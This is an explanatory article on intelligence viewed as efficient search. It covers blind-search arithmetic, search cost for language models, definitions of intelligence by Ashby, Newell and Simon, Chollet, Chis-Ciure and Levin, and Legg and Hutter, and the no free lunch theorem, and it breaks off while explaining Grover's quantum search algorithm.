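# Intelligence as Efficient Search: How Generalisation Beats Random Trial, and What That Means for Finding Rare Outputs

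## Search, rare outputs and generalisation: the basic ideas

Efficient search means finding something wanted among many possibilities without trying them all. One account of intelligence, which goes back at least to the cybernetics of the 1950s, equates it with efficient search. On this view, an intelligent system finds what it is after in far fewer trials than chance would need, because it learns from past trials about cases it has not tried. The same reasoning applies whether the thing found is useful or dangerous. The subject includes theorems on how many trials learning can save and when it can save none, as well as experimental work in which people use AI systems to look for proofs, proteins and software flaws that random guessing would almost never find.

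The *search space* is the set of all candidates that someone could try, and the *target* is the subset that counts as success. A *trial* consists of generating one candidate and checking it. The *verifier* is whatever does the checking, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a laboratory experiment. The *hit rate*, written p, is the probability that a single trial produces a candidate in the target.

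### A lock with ten dials

A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each opens at only one setting. The search space has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) settings, and the target has one member. A trial means setting the dials and pulling the shackle, and the pull serves as the verifier. A random setting opens the lock with probability p = 10⁻¹⁰. At one trial a second, trying every setting would take about 317 years, and a searcher who never repeats a setting can expect to succeed about halfway through.

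Now suppose the lock is faulty, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit. The searcher turns the first dial until it clicks, leaves it there and moves on to the second. Each dial has ten positions, so 100 trials are always enough, and the average is 55, which takes about a minute.

Both locks have the same number of settings, and one setting opens each. They differ in how much a trial reveals about untried settings. With the silent lock, a failure rules out only the setting just tried. With the clicking lock, if the lock stays silent when the first dial is at 3, that single trial rules out all one billion settings that begin with 3. Drawing correct conclusions about untried cases from cases already seen is called *generalisation*.

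Memory alone helps much less than the clicks do. Trying random settings on the silent lock and forgetting each one takes ten billion trials on average, and keeping a perfect list of failures reduces that to five billion. The clicks reduce it by a further factor of about ninety million. A lock that clicked only when its first five dials were all correct would fall in between, taking up to 200,000 trials, 100,000 for each half.

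The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) gave the general rule. If a solution has n components and each can take k values, there are kⁿ whole combinations to search, but only k × n possibilities if each component can be settled separately. Ashby's example has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each. Testing whole combinations at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. Testing a million every microsecond would reduce this to 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, "which is practically no change at all". Settling the components one by one takes 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one trial a second.

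Few real problems divide so neatly into parts that can be solved separately, and Ashby also described weaker kinds of help. One is continuity. If a small change in a design makes only a small change in its quality, a few samples show what the neighbouring designs are like. Chess is hard partly because it lacks this continuity, since moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position. Another kind of help is experience with similar problems. Ashby imagined a board on which some squares are solutions. If they lie at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials on average to find one. If past experience has shown that they lie in checkered quadrants, the searcher can jump to another quadrant after two blanks in a row, and the average falls to about 2.4. The gain is small, but like the gain from the clicks, it comes from using one trial to learn about other candidates. When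 one candidate carries no information about any other, no method beats blind search on average, as the "no free lunch" theorems establish.

### The arithmetic of blind search

Blind search draws candidates at random and learns nothing from earlier trials. Every trial then has the same probability p of success, and the expected number of trials up to and including the first success, E, is 1/p. This is because the searcher always makes one trial, and with probability 1 − p it fails and E more trials are expected. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

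The chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small this comes very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, and only the product np matters. For a hit rate of one in a million:

| Trials (n) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

If each random trial has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand trials will almost certainly find nothing. Three million will probably succeed, though about one in twenty searches of that length will still find nothing. Past failures don't change the odds, so after a million of them the expected wait is still another million trials.

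Rarity can also be measured in bits, as log₂(1/p), where p is the hit rate. An output with a hit rate of one in a million has a rarity of about 20 bits, and the right setting of the lock has about 33. Each additional bit doubles the expected number of blind trials. Bits are convenient because they add where probabilities multiply, so each dial of the lock contributes 3.3 bits. Knowledge can be measured on the same scale. Guidance that raises the hit rate from one in a million to one in a thousand provides about ten bits.

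Bits also set a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions a search needs. Ashby pointed out that a searcher who halves the remaining possibilities with every answer can single out one of N in about log₂ N steps, and that no sequence of such answers does better on average. For the lock, this means 34 questions at most. The clicking lock takes 55 trials on average because "is this digit a 3?" is a poor question, since the answer is much more likely to be "no" than "yes".

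All of this assumes a single hit rate, but hit rates vary across a collection of problems, and using their average gives misleading results. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) considers a case in which half the tasks have a hit rate of 0.9 and half have a hit rate of 0.1. The first attempt completes half of all tasks, the same as if every task had a hit rate of 0.5. But nine in ten of the failures are hard tasks, so a second attempt raises the total to only 59%, compared with 75% if every task had a hit rate of 0.5. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) extends the calculation to many repeated attempts by language models. If the distribution of hit rates follows a power law near zero, so that very hard problems are common enough, the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks only as a power of k, whereas the chance of continued failure on a single problem with a fixed hit rate shrinks exponentially.

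### The price of a trial

*Search cost* is the number of trials multiplied by the cost of each, in time, money or energy. If each trial costs a and succeeds with probability p, blind search costs a/p per success on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *Cost-of-Pass* to compare language models. They divide the expected cost of one attempt by the probability that the attempt is correct. If the model can never produce a correct answer, the ratio is infinite.

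A method that costs c times as much per trial lowers the cost per success only if it raises the hit rate by more than a factor of c. Suppose a trial costs one cent and succeeds once in a million times, so that each success costs $10,000 on average. A method that costs ten cents a trial and succeeds five times in a million has a higher hit rate, but each success costs $20,000. If it succeeds fifty times in a million, each success costs $2,000.

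Erol and colleagues found that, among models from 2024 and early 2025, the cheapest way to get a correct answer depended on the task. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, cost more per token (a word or piece of a word) but were still the cheapest option for hard mathematics. For basic arithmetic, small models with low prices were cheapest. Taking a majority vote over several answers rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra cost.

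A newer example comes from formal mathematics, where programs such as Lean check every step of a proof mechanically. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act, on 100 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition. The system solved 89 problems at $20.63 each when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was set to reason briefly at each step, and 99 at $5.34 each when it was set to reason at length. Longer reasoning made each step more expensive, but the system had to run far fewer checks.

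Checking an output also costs money, sometimes more than generating it. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, counts 20 seconds of human inspection per image at $50 an hour, or about 28 cents. If the image cost four cents to generate, making generation free would cut the total cost of a trial by only an eighth. Another way to save is to move the whole search to a medium where it takes less time or effort. Ashby gives the example of Neptune, which Le Verrier and Adams found in months by searching with pencil and paper, when searching with a telescope might have taken a lifetime.

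Whether to try again depends on the price of an attempt and its hit rate. Huang replayed recorded runs of a coding agent, built on the OpenHands software, over 500 programming tasks. Each retry started with no information from the failed attempt. One attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks at $0.70 per completion, and up to four attempts completed 70.0% at $1.32. If every task had had the same hit rate, up to four attempts would have completed 97% at the same cost per completion as one attempt. The extra completions from the fourth attempt cost about $10 each.

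Moalla and colleagues compared fresh attempts of this kind with a single long one. After each proof that Lean rejects, their harness has a model summarise the verified progress and the lessons from the failure, and work continues from there. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one long attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, while three fresh attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. However, five problems is a small sample, and repeated fresh attempts reached higher success rates with larger budgets. In a separate test of the summaries' effect, adding them raised the number of Putnam problems solved by the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash from 554 to 598 out of 672. The summaries help guide the search for a proof, though far less completely than the clicks guide someone opening the lock.

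### Rare under which way of sampling?

A hit rate depends on both the target and the way of sampling. Suppose the owner of the ten-dial lock set it to the phone number of someone in town. A thief who spins the dials at random has a hit rate of one in ten billion. A thief who draws at random from a list of the town's 50,000 phone numbers has a hit rate of one in 50,000, so the rarity falls from 33 bits to under 16 although the lock is the same. But the list can hurt if the owner chose ten digits at random, because the combination is then very unlikely to be on it, and if it isn't, the second thief will never open the lock.

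"Rare" means rare under a stated way of sampling. An output that almost never appears when people ask a language model ordinary questions may be common under an unusual prompt or after further training. A figure such as "one in a million" is therefore incomplete without the model, prompts and settings that produced it.

### How a language model draws its answers

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A particular answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, comes up about once in 38,000 samples. With uniform draws from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same answer would come up once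 in 10⁵⁰⁰ samples. The hit rate for a question is the sum of these products over every answer that counts as correct, which may include very many wordings.

Training sets these probabilities. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes next-token prediction as the fundamental training objective of modern language models. At each position, the training procedure takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and it adjusts the model to reduce the total. With base-2 logarithms, this total is the rarity of the text in bits when sampling from the model. Pretraining therefore makes human-like text less rare among the model's outputs. The pretrained model is called a *base model*.

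*Reinforcement learning* usually follows pretraining. The model samples answers, a verifier or another source of reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a simple version, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which draws answers from the pretrained model, discards those with zero reward, and trains on the rest by next-token prediction. If what the model learns generalises, the hit rate also rises on questions outside the training set. Developers can then raise the hit rate further when the model is answering, by using longer reasoning or more samples. This practice had become widespread by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

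The arithmetic of blind search also applies inside this kind of training. If each answer to a question has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct and the procedure draws a thousand answers, then 999 times in 1,000 it discards them all, and the model learns nothing from that question.

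## Definitions that treat intelligence as efficient search

Since the 1940s, several writers have described intelligence as a kind of search, and some have proposed ways to measure it. One measure is how small a target the searcher hits, another is how much effort it saves compared with a random walk, and another is how little information it needs to learn a skill. A system can score high on one measure and low on another.

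### From Turing's remark to heuristic search

Alan Turing suggested in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He meant searches by brains for combinations with particular properties, and he compared them with evolution, which searches for combinations of genes that survive. This description gives no way to tell a better searcher from a worse one.

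In 1956 Ashby proposed a countable quantity, the "power of appropriate selection". He argued that producing correct answers is easy because any long enough random sequence contains them. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings of that length. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules stand for binary digits, the molecules in one cubic centimetre spell out this equation more than 100,000 times a second. They also spell out every false equation of the same length. A child doodling at random would eventually write the false equations too, but stops writing them after learning mathematics.

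Ashby measured selection in bits. The number of bits, like rarity, depends on the set being chosen from. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to phone makes a one-bit selection, and a secretary who then finds that plumber among 50,000 numbers in the directory makes a 15.6-bit one. Ashby concluded that a machine can select more than its designer did, because a small selection by the designer can start a much larger one. He wanted a machine that would solve problems and had no interest in the "real" nature of intelligence. He treated the time the machine would take as a separate matter.

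Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, treated limited time as central to intelligence. Their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) proposed the *heuristic search hypothesis*, which says that systems that manipulate symbols, including computers and, in their view, people, solve problems by generating candidate solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. Such a system shows intelligence to the extent that it generates real solutions early.

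Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A person could try random numbers for X until one fits, but someone who knows algebra can subtract CX and then B from both sides, divide, and reach the answer without any mistakes. Mistakes are harder to avoid in chess. A player who considers 30 moves at each of four successive turns has 810,000 lines to examine, while one who considers only the three most promising has 81. Newell and Simon reported that chess programs of their time examined trees that could have a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. They concluded that the "amount of search is not a measure of the amount of intelligence" shown, and that a problem is hard because solving it without the relevant knowledge would take a great deal of search.

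### Bits of optimisation and efficiency in learning

In his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, defines a system's *optimisation power* by how rare outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved are. He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, counts those at least as good as the one achieved, and divides by the total number. If this fraction is p, the optimisation power is log₂(1/p) bits.

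The preference ordering determines what counts as the target, and any outcome ranks first under some ordering. Any sequence of 30 coin flips, for example, hits a one-in-a-billion target if someone wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore argues that attributing preferences to a system is justified only if describing the preferences, and then using them to predict what happens, gives a shorter total description than listing the events directly.

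A reader of the essay objected that the formula doesn't account for the number of trials, and this seems right. Opening the ten-dial lock scores 33 bits whether the searcher listens for clicks for a minute or tries random settings for centuries. Yudkowsky distinguished these bits from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". That definition also covers the resources used in the search and the range of problems, which the formula leaves out.

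François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task, his formula multiplies the skill a system reaches by

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

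and then averages over possible courses of training and over tasks, giving more weight to tasks that people value more.

All three terms in the fraction come from *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Each is measured as a fraction of the shortest program that performs a task well enough. *Priors* are the fraction that the system's initial state already supplies. *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the program's length. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction still missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with difficulty 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.6, the first scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1 and the second scores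 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. The example shows that the simplest rule that fits past cases is not always the best one for new cases. The point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly.

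Chollet's formula accounts for information but not computation. A system that learned from few examples could generate and discard a billion candidate programs for each task without lowering its score. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. He says his definition is meant to guide research and the design of tests, such as his own benchmark, ARC, and is not the "one true" definition.

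### Search efficiency as a single number

The most direct attempt to define intelligence as efficient search comes from biology. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, wanted a measure that would apply to cells and tissues as well as to animals with brains. They describe a problem by its possible states (some of which are goals), the moves between states with their costs, the constraints that forbid some moves, a way of ranking states, and a *horizon*, the number of steps ahead that the system takes into account. Search efficiency is then

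K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the expected work needed to reach a goal by a random walk that picks among the allowed moves without preference, and τ_agent is the expected work for the system under study. A system that does no better than chance has K = 0, and each increase of 1 in K means the system needs a tenth as much work, which corresponds to 3.32 bits. In principle this is physical work, such as the energy a cell uses, but both worked examples measure time instead.

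For the lock with clicking dials, random settings take 10¹⁰ trials on average and listening takes 55, so K is about 8.3. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that K adds up over the stages of a search if the savings at each stage multiply, but the lock doesn't meet that condition. On one dial, listening takes 5.5 trials on average and random turning takes 10, which gives K = 0.26, so ten dials add up to only 2.6. The rest of the 8.3 comes from being able to treat the dials separately.

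#### The amoeba

The first example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that follows gradients of a chemical called cyclic AMP. The amoeba has to reach a food patch 100 micrometres away, or ten cell lengths. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time for an amoeba moving at random as L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how fast an undirected cell spreads out. With D between 30 and 40 square micrometres a minute, this gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, with a midpoint of 17,500. They estimate that an amoeba following the gradient takes about 100 seconds. The ratio is about 175, so K is about 2.2.

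The 100 seconds looks too short given the paper's own figures, which have the cell pushing out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If the cell advances by one protrusion each time, it needs about 500 seconds to cover the distance, and K falls to about 1.5. The amoeba still does about 35 times better than chance.

#### The flatworm

The second example is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. In an experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues, about 83% of worms placed in a barium chloride solution lost their heads within three days. The worms stayed in the solution and by day 37 had grown complete new heads that tolerated it. In those heads, about 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 annotated gene sequences were more active or less active than usual.

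Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a change in ten of these 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells, and the calculation lets each of them try one combination every 30 hours, the length of a division cycle. One pass through all the combinations would take 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, and K is about 21. (The article also describes the saving as "ten-billion-fold", which doesn't match this figure.)

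The result depends heavily on the assumed number of working combinations. A random searcher needs 5.6 × 10²⁷ trials on average only if exactly one combination works. If M combinations work, the expected number of trials falls by a factor of M, and K falls by log₁₀ M. With 10¹² working combinations, the random search would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ seconds, and K would be 9.3.

A trillion working combinations would be only about one in 5.6 × 10¹⁵ of the total. If six particular genes had to change and the other four could be any of the rest, about 2 × 10¹² combinations would work. Nobody has measured the fraction that work. If it were as high as one in three million, the worm would be doing no better than chance and K would be zero, because 100,000 cells can try about three million combinations in 37 days.

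Other choices matter as much:

| Assumptions about the flatworm | K |
|---|---|
| Ten genes out of 2,700, one working combination | 21.3 |
| Ten genes out of 2,700, 10¹² working combinations | 9.3 |
| Five genes out of 2,700, one working combination | 8.6 |
| Ten genes out of all 138,026 sequences, one working combination | 38.4 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin call 21 a minimum because they restricted the search to genes that turned out to matter and let all the stem cells search in parallel. Those choices lower K. But they also assumed that only one combination works, which raises K, possibly by more, so 21 is not a lower bound. The gene data also come from finished heads, so they show where the worm ended up but are little evidence of whether its cells tried many combinations on the way or followed a response that evolution had already supplied.

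### How much depends on the baseline?

The main weakness of any score that compares a system with chance is that someone has to decide what chance means, as both the flatworm and the amoeba show. For the amoeba, the formula L²/D gives roughly the time to drift 100 micrometres in some direction. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common version, L²/2D, halves that time and lowers K by 0.3. Finding a particular patch by chance takes longer than drifting that far. In a dish with a radius of one millimetre, a random walker that starts 100 micrometres from the centre of a patch with a radius of 10 micrometres needs about two million seconds on average to find it. If the amoeba's own time stays at 100 seconds, K rises to about 4.3.

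It can also be unclear what counts as a constraint and what counts as the system's own choice. A ball released on the side of a bowl reaches the bottom much sooner than a random walk over the bowl's surface would. If the laws of motion count as constraints, the ball has only one possible path, the baseline follows the same path, and K is zero. If the ball counts as free to move in any direction, K is well above zero. A cell is also a physical system, so it is similarly unclear how much of its chemistry to count as a constraint.

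Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random baseline. They require the random walk to have the same allowed moves and the same costs as the system, and they argue that an explicit formula at least exposes the assumptions to criticism. There is also a stronger reply. When two systems work on the same problem, the baseline cancels:

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(τ₂ / τ₁)

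If another strain of flatworm took 74 days to grow a tolerant head, its K would be 0.3 lower, whatever anyone assumed about gene combinations. K is therefore safe for ranking systems on the same problem, but there it adds nothing to the ratio of the time or other resources they use. Comparisons across different problems are much weaker. The gap between a K of 2.2 for the amoeba and 21 for the flatworm mostly reflects how the two search spaces were defined. Reading it as a difference in intelligence would be a mistake, though Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to place amoebae, flatworms and vertebrate brains on one scale.

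### Lookup tables and narrow solvers

A thief who has the lock's combination written down opens it on the first trial. This thief scores K = 10, while the thief who listens for clicks scores 8.3, even though the first thief has worked nothing out. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar objection to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its conversation from a person's. Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up every reply in an enormous table.

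One reply is to count the trials used to make the table. Someone had to find the combination, which takes about five billion trials on a silent lock. If the table is used only once, counting those trials removes nearly all of its advantage. The number of trials per opening becomes negligible over billions of openings, which is the right result if the question is how efficiently the system can open this lock from now on.

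Chollet's definition instead gives the table a score of zero. If the initial system already contains the solution, nothing remains to be generalised, so the difficulty term is zero. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the process that produced the table, just as he attributes a chess program's skill to the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. A person's skill at chess is good evidence of a wider ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a machine may have reached the same skill without that ability.

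Narrow solvers raise a milder form of the same issue. K describes performance on one problem, so a program that can only open one make of lock may have a very high K. A measure of general intelligence has to combine results over many problems, and someone has to choose the problems and their weights. Chollet does this openly, by tying his measure to tasks that matter to people. The result is not a neutral scale for all possible minds, but this seems better than leaving the choice hidden.

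### Acting well without searching

Skilled people often seem not to search, as when a chess master sees a good move at once. Newell and Simon attributed this to recognition in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*. They estimated that a master has stored about 50,000 patterns of pieces, along with what to do when each appears. Recognising a rare pattern can provide a lot of information about the right move, and so replace a lot of search.

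Better chess players search less, which fits a definition that measures intelligence by the search a system avoids better than it fits the claim that intelligence consists of searching. Newell and Simon answered that a system goes back to searching whenever its knowledge runs out. A chess master goes straight to the move in a familiar position but has to examine alternatives in an unfamiliar one.

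A trained neural network passes its input through a series of layers to produce an output. The layers might recognise the answer directly, or they might generate several candidates and compare them, and the output alone doesn't show which. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network, and found internal representations of good moves two turns ahead that affected the move it chose next. This is evidence that the network looks ahead, but it doesn't show that the network compares rival lines of play and discards the worse ones, as a conventional chess program does.

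Search is easier to see in training and in written reasoning. Training is a search over the network's adjustable numbers, so a network that answers at once may rely on a very long search done beforehand. A language model that reasons in writing can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, whatever its layers do to produce each word. Anyone who claims that a model "searches" or "only recognises" needs to specify which kind of search they mean.

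The dispute does not affect scores that count only results and resources used. Two systems that reach the same answers with the same resources have the same K, even if only one compares candidates internally. The difference matters more for predicting how a system will handle unfamiliar problems. A system that relies on stored patterns may fail on problems where one that can also compare alternatives would only slow down.

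### Changing the problem

Much good problem-solving consists of seeing the problem differently. In Newell and Simon's example, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. One could try every arrangement, or count the squares of each colour. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

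Someone who sees this has stopped searching the arrangements rather than searched them efficiently. Newell and Simon suggested that the search had moved to the space of possible ways to represent the problem. They admitted that this space was "largely unexplored territory". Without a description of it, their reply is hard to test, because any insight could count as an efficient search of some unspecified space.

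K is especially hard to apply here because it is defined for a given problem space. Chis-Ciure and Levin emphasise that organisms change their own constraints, which they regard as a hallmark of biological intelligence. Once the constraints change, the random walk used as the baseline could start in either the old space or the new one, and K includes the saving from the reformulation only if it starts in the old one. For a searcher who discovers that the lock's dials click, K is 8.3 if the random walk covers whole combinations, but only 0.26 per dial if it covers one dial at a time. The old space seems the better baseline when the system made the discovery itself, and the new one when somebody told it.

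### A definition that leaves efficiency out

Not everyone thinks that efficiency belongs in the definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected dozens of definitions from psychology and AI and condensed them into one, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−c(μ)) × V(π, μ)

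The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, and c(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

Legg and Hutter considered adding a limit on resources to their definition of intelligence and rejected it as "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if a new kind of computer made machines enormously capable, it would be odd to call those machines unintelligent just because they used a lot of computation. They also argued that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would call even Block's lookup table intelligent, however wasteful it was, if it really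 succeeded in a wide range of environments.

The score still reflects some of the search, because an agent that makes a million bad moves before finding a good one will do poorly wherever rewards shrink with time. However, the score ignores how much an agent computes between moves. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, can't run on any computer. Under a definition based on the amount of search, such an agent would get no credit for answers it could never produce with finite computation.

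Legg and Hutter's score leaves out the comparison with a random walk, but it still requires a contestable choice. The length of the shortest program depends on the choice of *reference machine*, which is like the choice of a programming language. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a suitable choice can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its results in any one environment we pick. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but those that take 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score.

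### What a definition can settle

Suppose one system solves 90 problems out of 100, using a million trials on each, while another solves 60, using ten trials on each. If every trial uses the same resources, the second system's K is higher by 5 on every problem that both solve. If only success counts, the first is better. No experiment could show which is "really" more intelligent, because K and the number of problems solved measure different things. Someone with a fixed budget may prefer the second system, but someone who needs a solution to one of the 30 or more problems that only the first can solve will have to run the million trials.

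A definition can settle what to count and in what units, and it can show that two people who seem to disagree are measuring different things, but it can't settle whether an amoeba thinks. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that real cognition requires internal states that represent things in the world and can misrepresent them, and that flexible behaviour in cells doesn't establish that they have such states. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms store electrical patterns which specify how many heads to regrow, and that these patterns can differ from the worm's current body. They accept that a high K isn't the same as cognition in Adams's sense, but the flatworm evidence bears on his question in a way that K does not.

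A definition also cannot guarantee that efficient search is possible, because that depends on the problem and the system. If solutions follow no pattern, as with the silent lock, intelligence cannot make the search more efficient. Newell and Simon pointed out that a pattern helps only if the system can detect it and use it to decide what to try next.

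## Theorems on search without usable structure

When a search space has no pattern, mathematicians can prove exactly how little work any method can save. They have proved much less about problems with visible structure, such as a list of rules the answer must obey. Many claims about how hard those problems are rest on assumptions, and one of the most widely used assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

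### The no free lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready studied searches over a finite set of candidates. An *objective function* gives each candidate a value from a finite set. A search method evaluates candidates one at a time and may use all the earlier candidates and their values to choose the next one.

The *no free lunch theorem* compares any two search methods that never repeat a trial. Averaged over all possible objective functions, both have the same chance of obtaining any given sequence of values in their first m trials. They therefore perform equally well on average by every measure that depends only on those values, such as the best score found or the number of trials before the first success.

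A case with three candidates, A, B and C, is small enough to check by hand. If each candidate has a value of 0 or 1, there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. One searcher always tries A, then B, then C. An adaptive searcher tries B first, then A if B's value is 1 or C if it is 0.

| Values of A, B, C | Seen by the fixed searcher | Seen by the adaptive searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
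| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both searchers get the same eight sequences, once each, in a different order. Seven of the functions contain a 1, and each searcher needs 11 trials in total to find a 1 in all seven.

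Any other method would do the same. Whichever candidate it tries first, four functions give that candidate a 0 and four give it a 1. The first value therefore leaves four functions, which split evenly again on the next candidate. The third trial separates the last two, so each sequence of values comes from exactly one function. With N candidates and k possible values, there are kᴺ functions, and each sequence of m values comes from k^(N−m) of them, whatever the method.

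The result applies even to methods that look foolish. On average over all functions, moving towards high scores works no better than moving away from them.

### Why intelligence still helps

The average in the theorem gives every function the same weight, and the conclusion can fail when some functions are more likely than others. Suppose the values in the small example never fall from A to C. Only four functions remain, and three of them contain a 1. On those three, a searcher who starts with C always finds a 1 on the first trial, while one who goes from A to C needs two trials on average. If the values instead never rise from A to C, starting with A is better, so an assumption about the problem helps only if it is correct.

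Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition in 2001. All methods perform equally over a set of equally weighted functions if and only if shuffling any function's values among the candidates always gives a function in the set. With three candidates and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions meet this condition. With ten candidates and two values, about one in 10³⁰⁵ does. Some natural problems still meet it. The silent lock is one, because its single working combination could be anywhere.

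Few of all possible functions have a pattern that allows a short description. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions that give each of 1,000 candidates a 0 or a 1, and writing one out in full takes 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one function in 2¹⁰⁰ has one. Almost every function the theorem averages over is therefore close to a list of coin flips. Real problems mostly come from physical laws, evolution or human design, and they have regularities that coin flips lack. In many, similar candidates have similar values.

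William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch* to argue that evolution could not find complex organisms unless a designer had supplied information. But the theorem would count against evolution only if fitness were scattered over genomes at random. Many mutations change fitness only slightly, so the neighbours of a successful genome are often successful too. Wolpert himself rejected Dembski's use of the theorem as too vague to assess.

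Chollet used the same theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which argues that an AI could not improve itself into something vastly more intelligent. He took the theorem to show that general intelligence does not exist, since no method beats chance across all possible problems, and concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is a highly ordered special case. Human brains evolved under the demands of life in small groups of foragers, yet they can also design spacecraft.

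Yudkowsky's reply seems right about the theorem. The theorem rules out a method that beats chance on average over every mathematically possible problem, but nobody needs such a method. It does not limit how much of the real world one method can handle. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet noted that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which practically relevant tasks do not follow. The other arguments in Chollet's essay, such as that intelligence depends on its surroundings and culture, do not rely on the theorem.

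### One target in a black box

In a *black box* search, the only way to learn about a candidate is to submit it to the verifier. If exactly one of N candidates is the target, and each is equally likely to be it, a searcher who never repeats a trial needs (N + 1)/2 trials on average, as with the silent lock. No order of trials improves on this. In the small example, both searchers take two trials on average over the three functions with a single 1.

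A quantum computer can do better. The algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 starts with all N candidates in *superposition*, a state in which each candidate has a number called an *amplitude*. Reading out the state yields one candidate, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. At first every amplitude is 1/√N, so reading out immediately would be no better than guessing. Each step of the algorithm then does two things:

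1. It runs the verifier on the superposition, which reverses the sign of the target's amplitude.
2. It reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude a becomes 2 × average − a.

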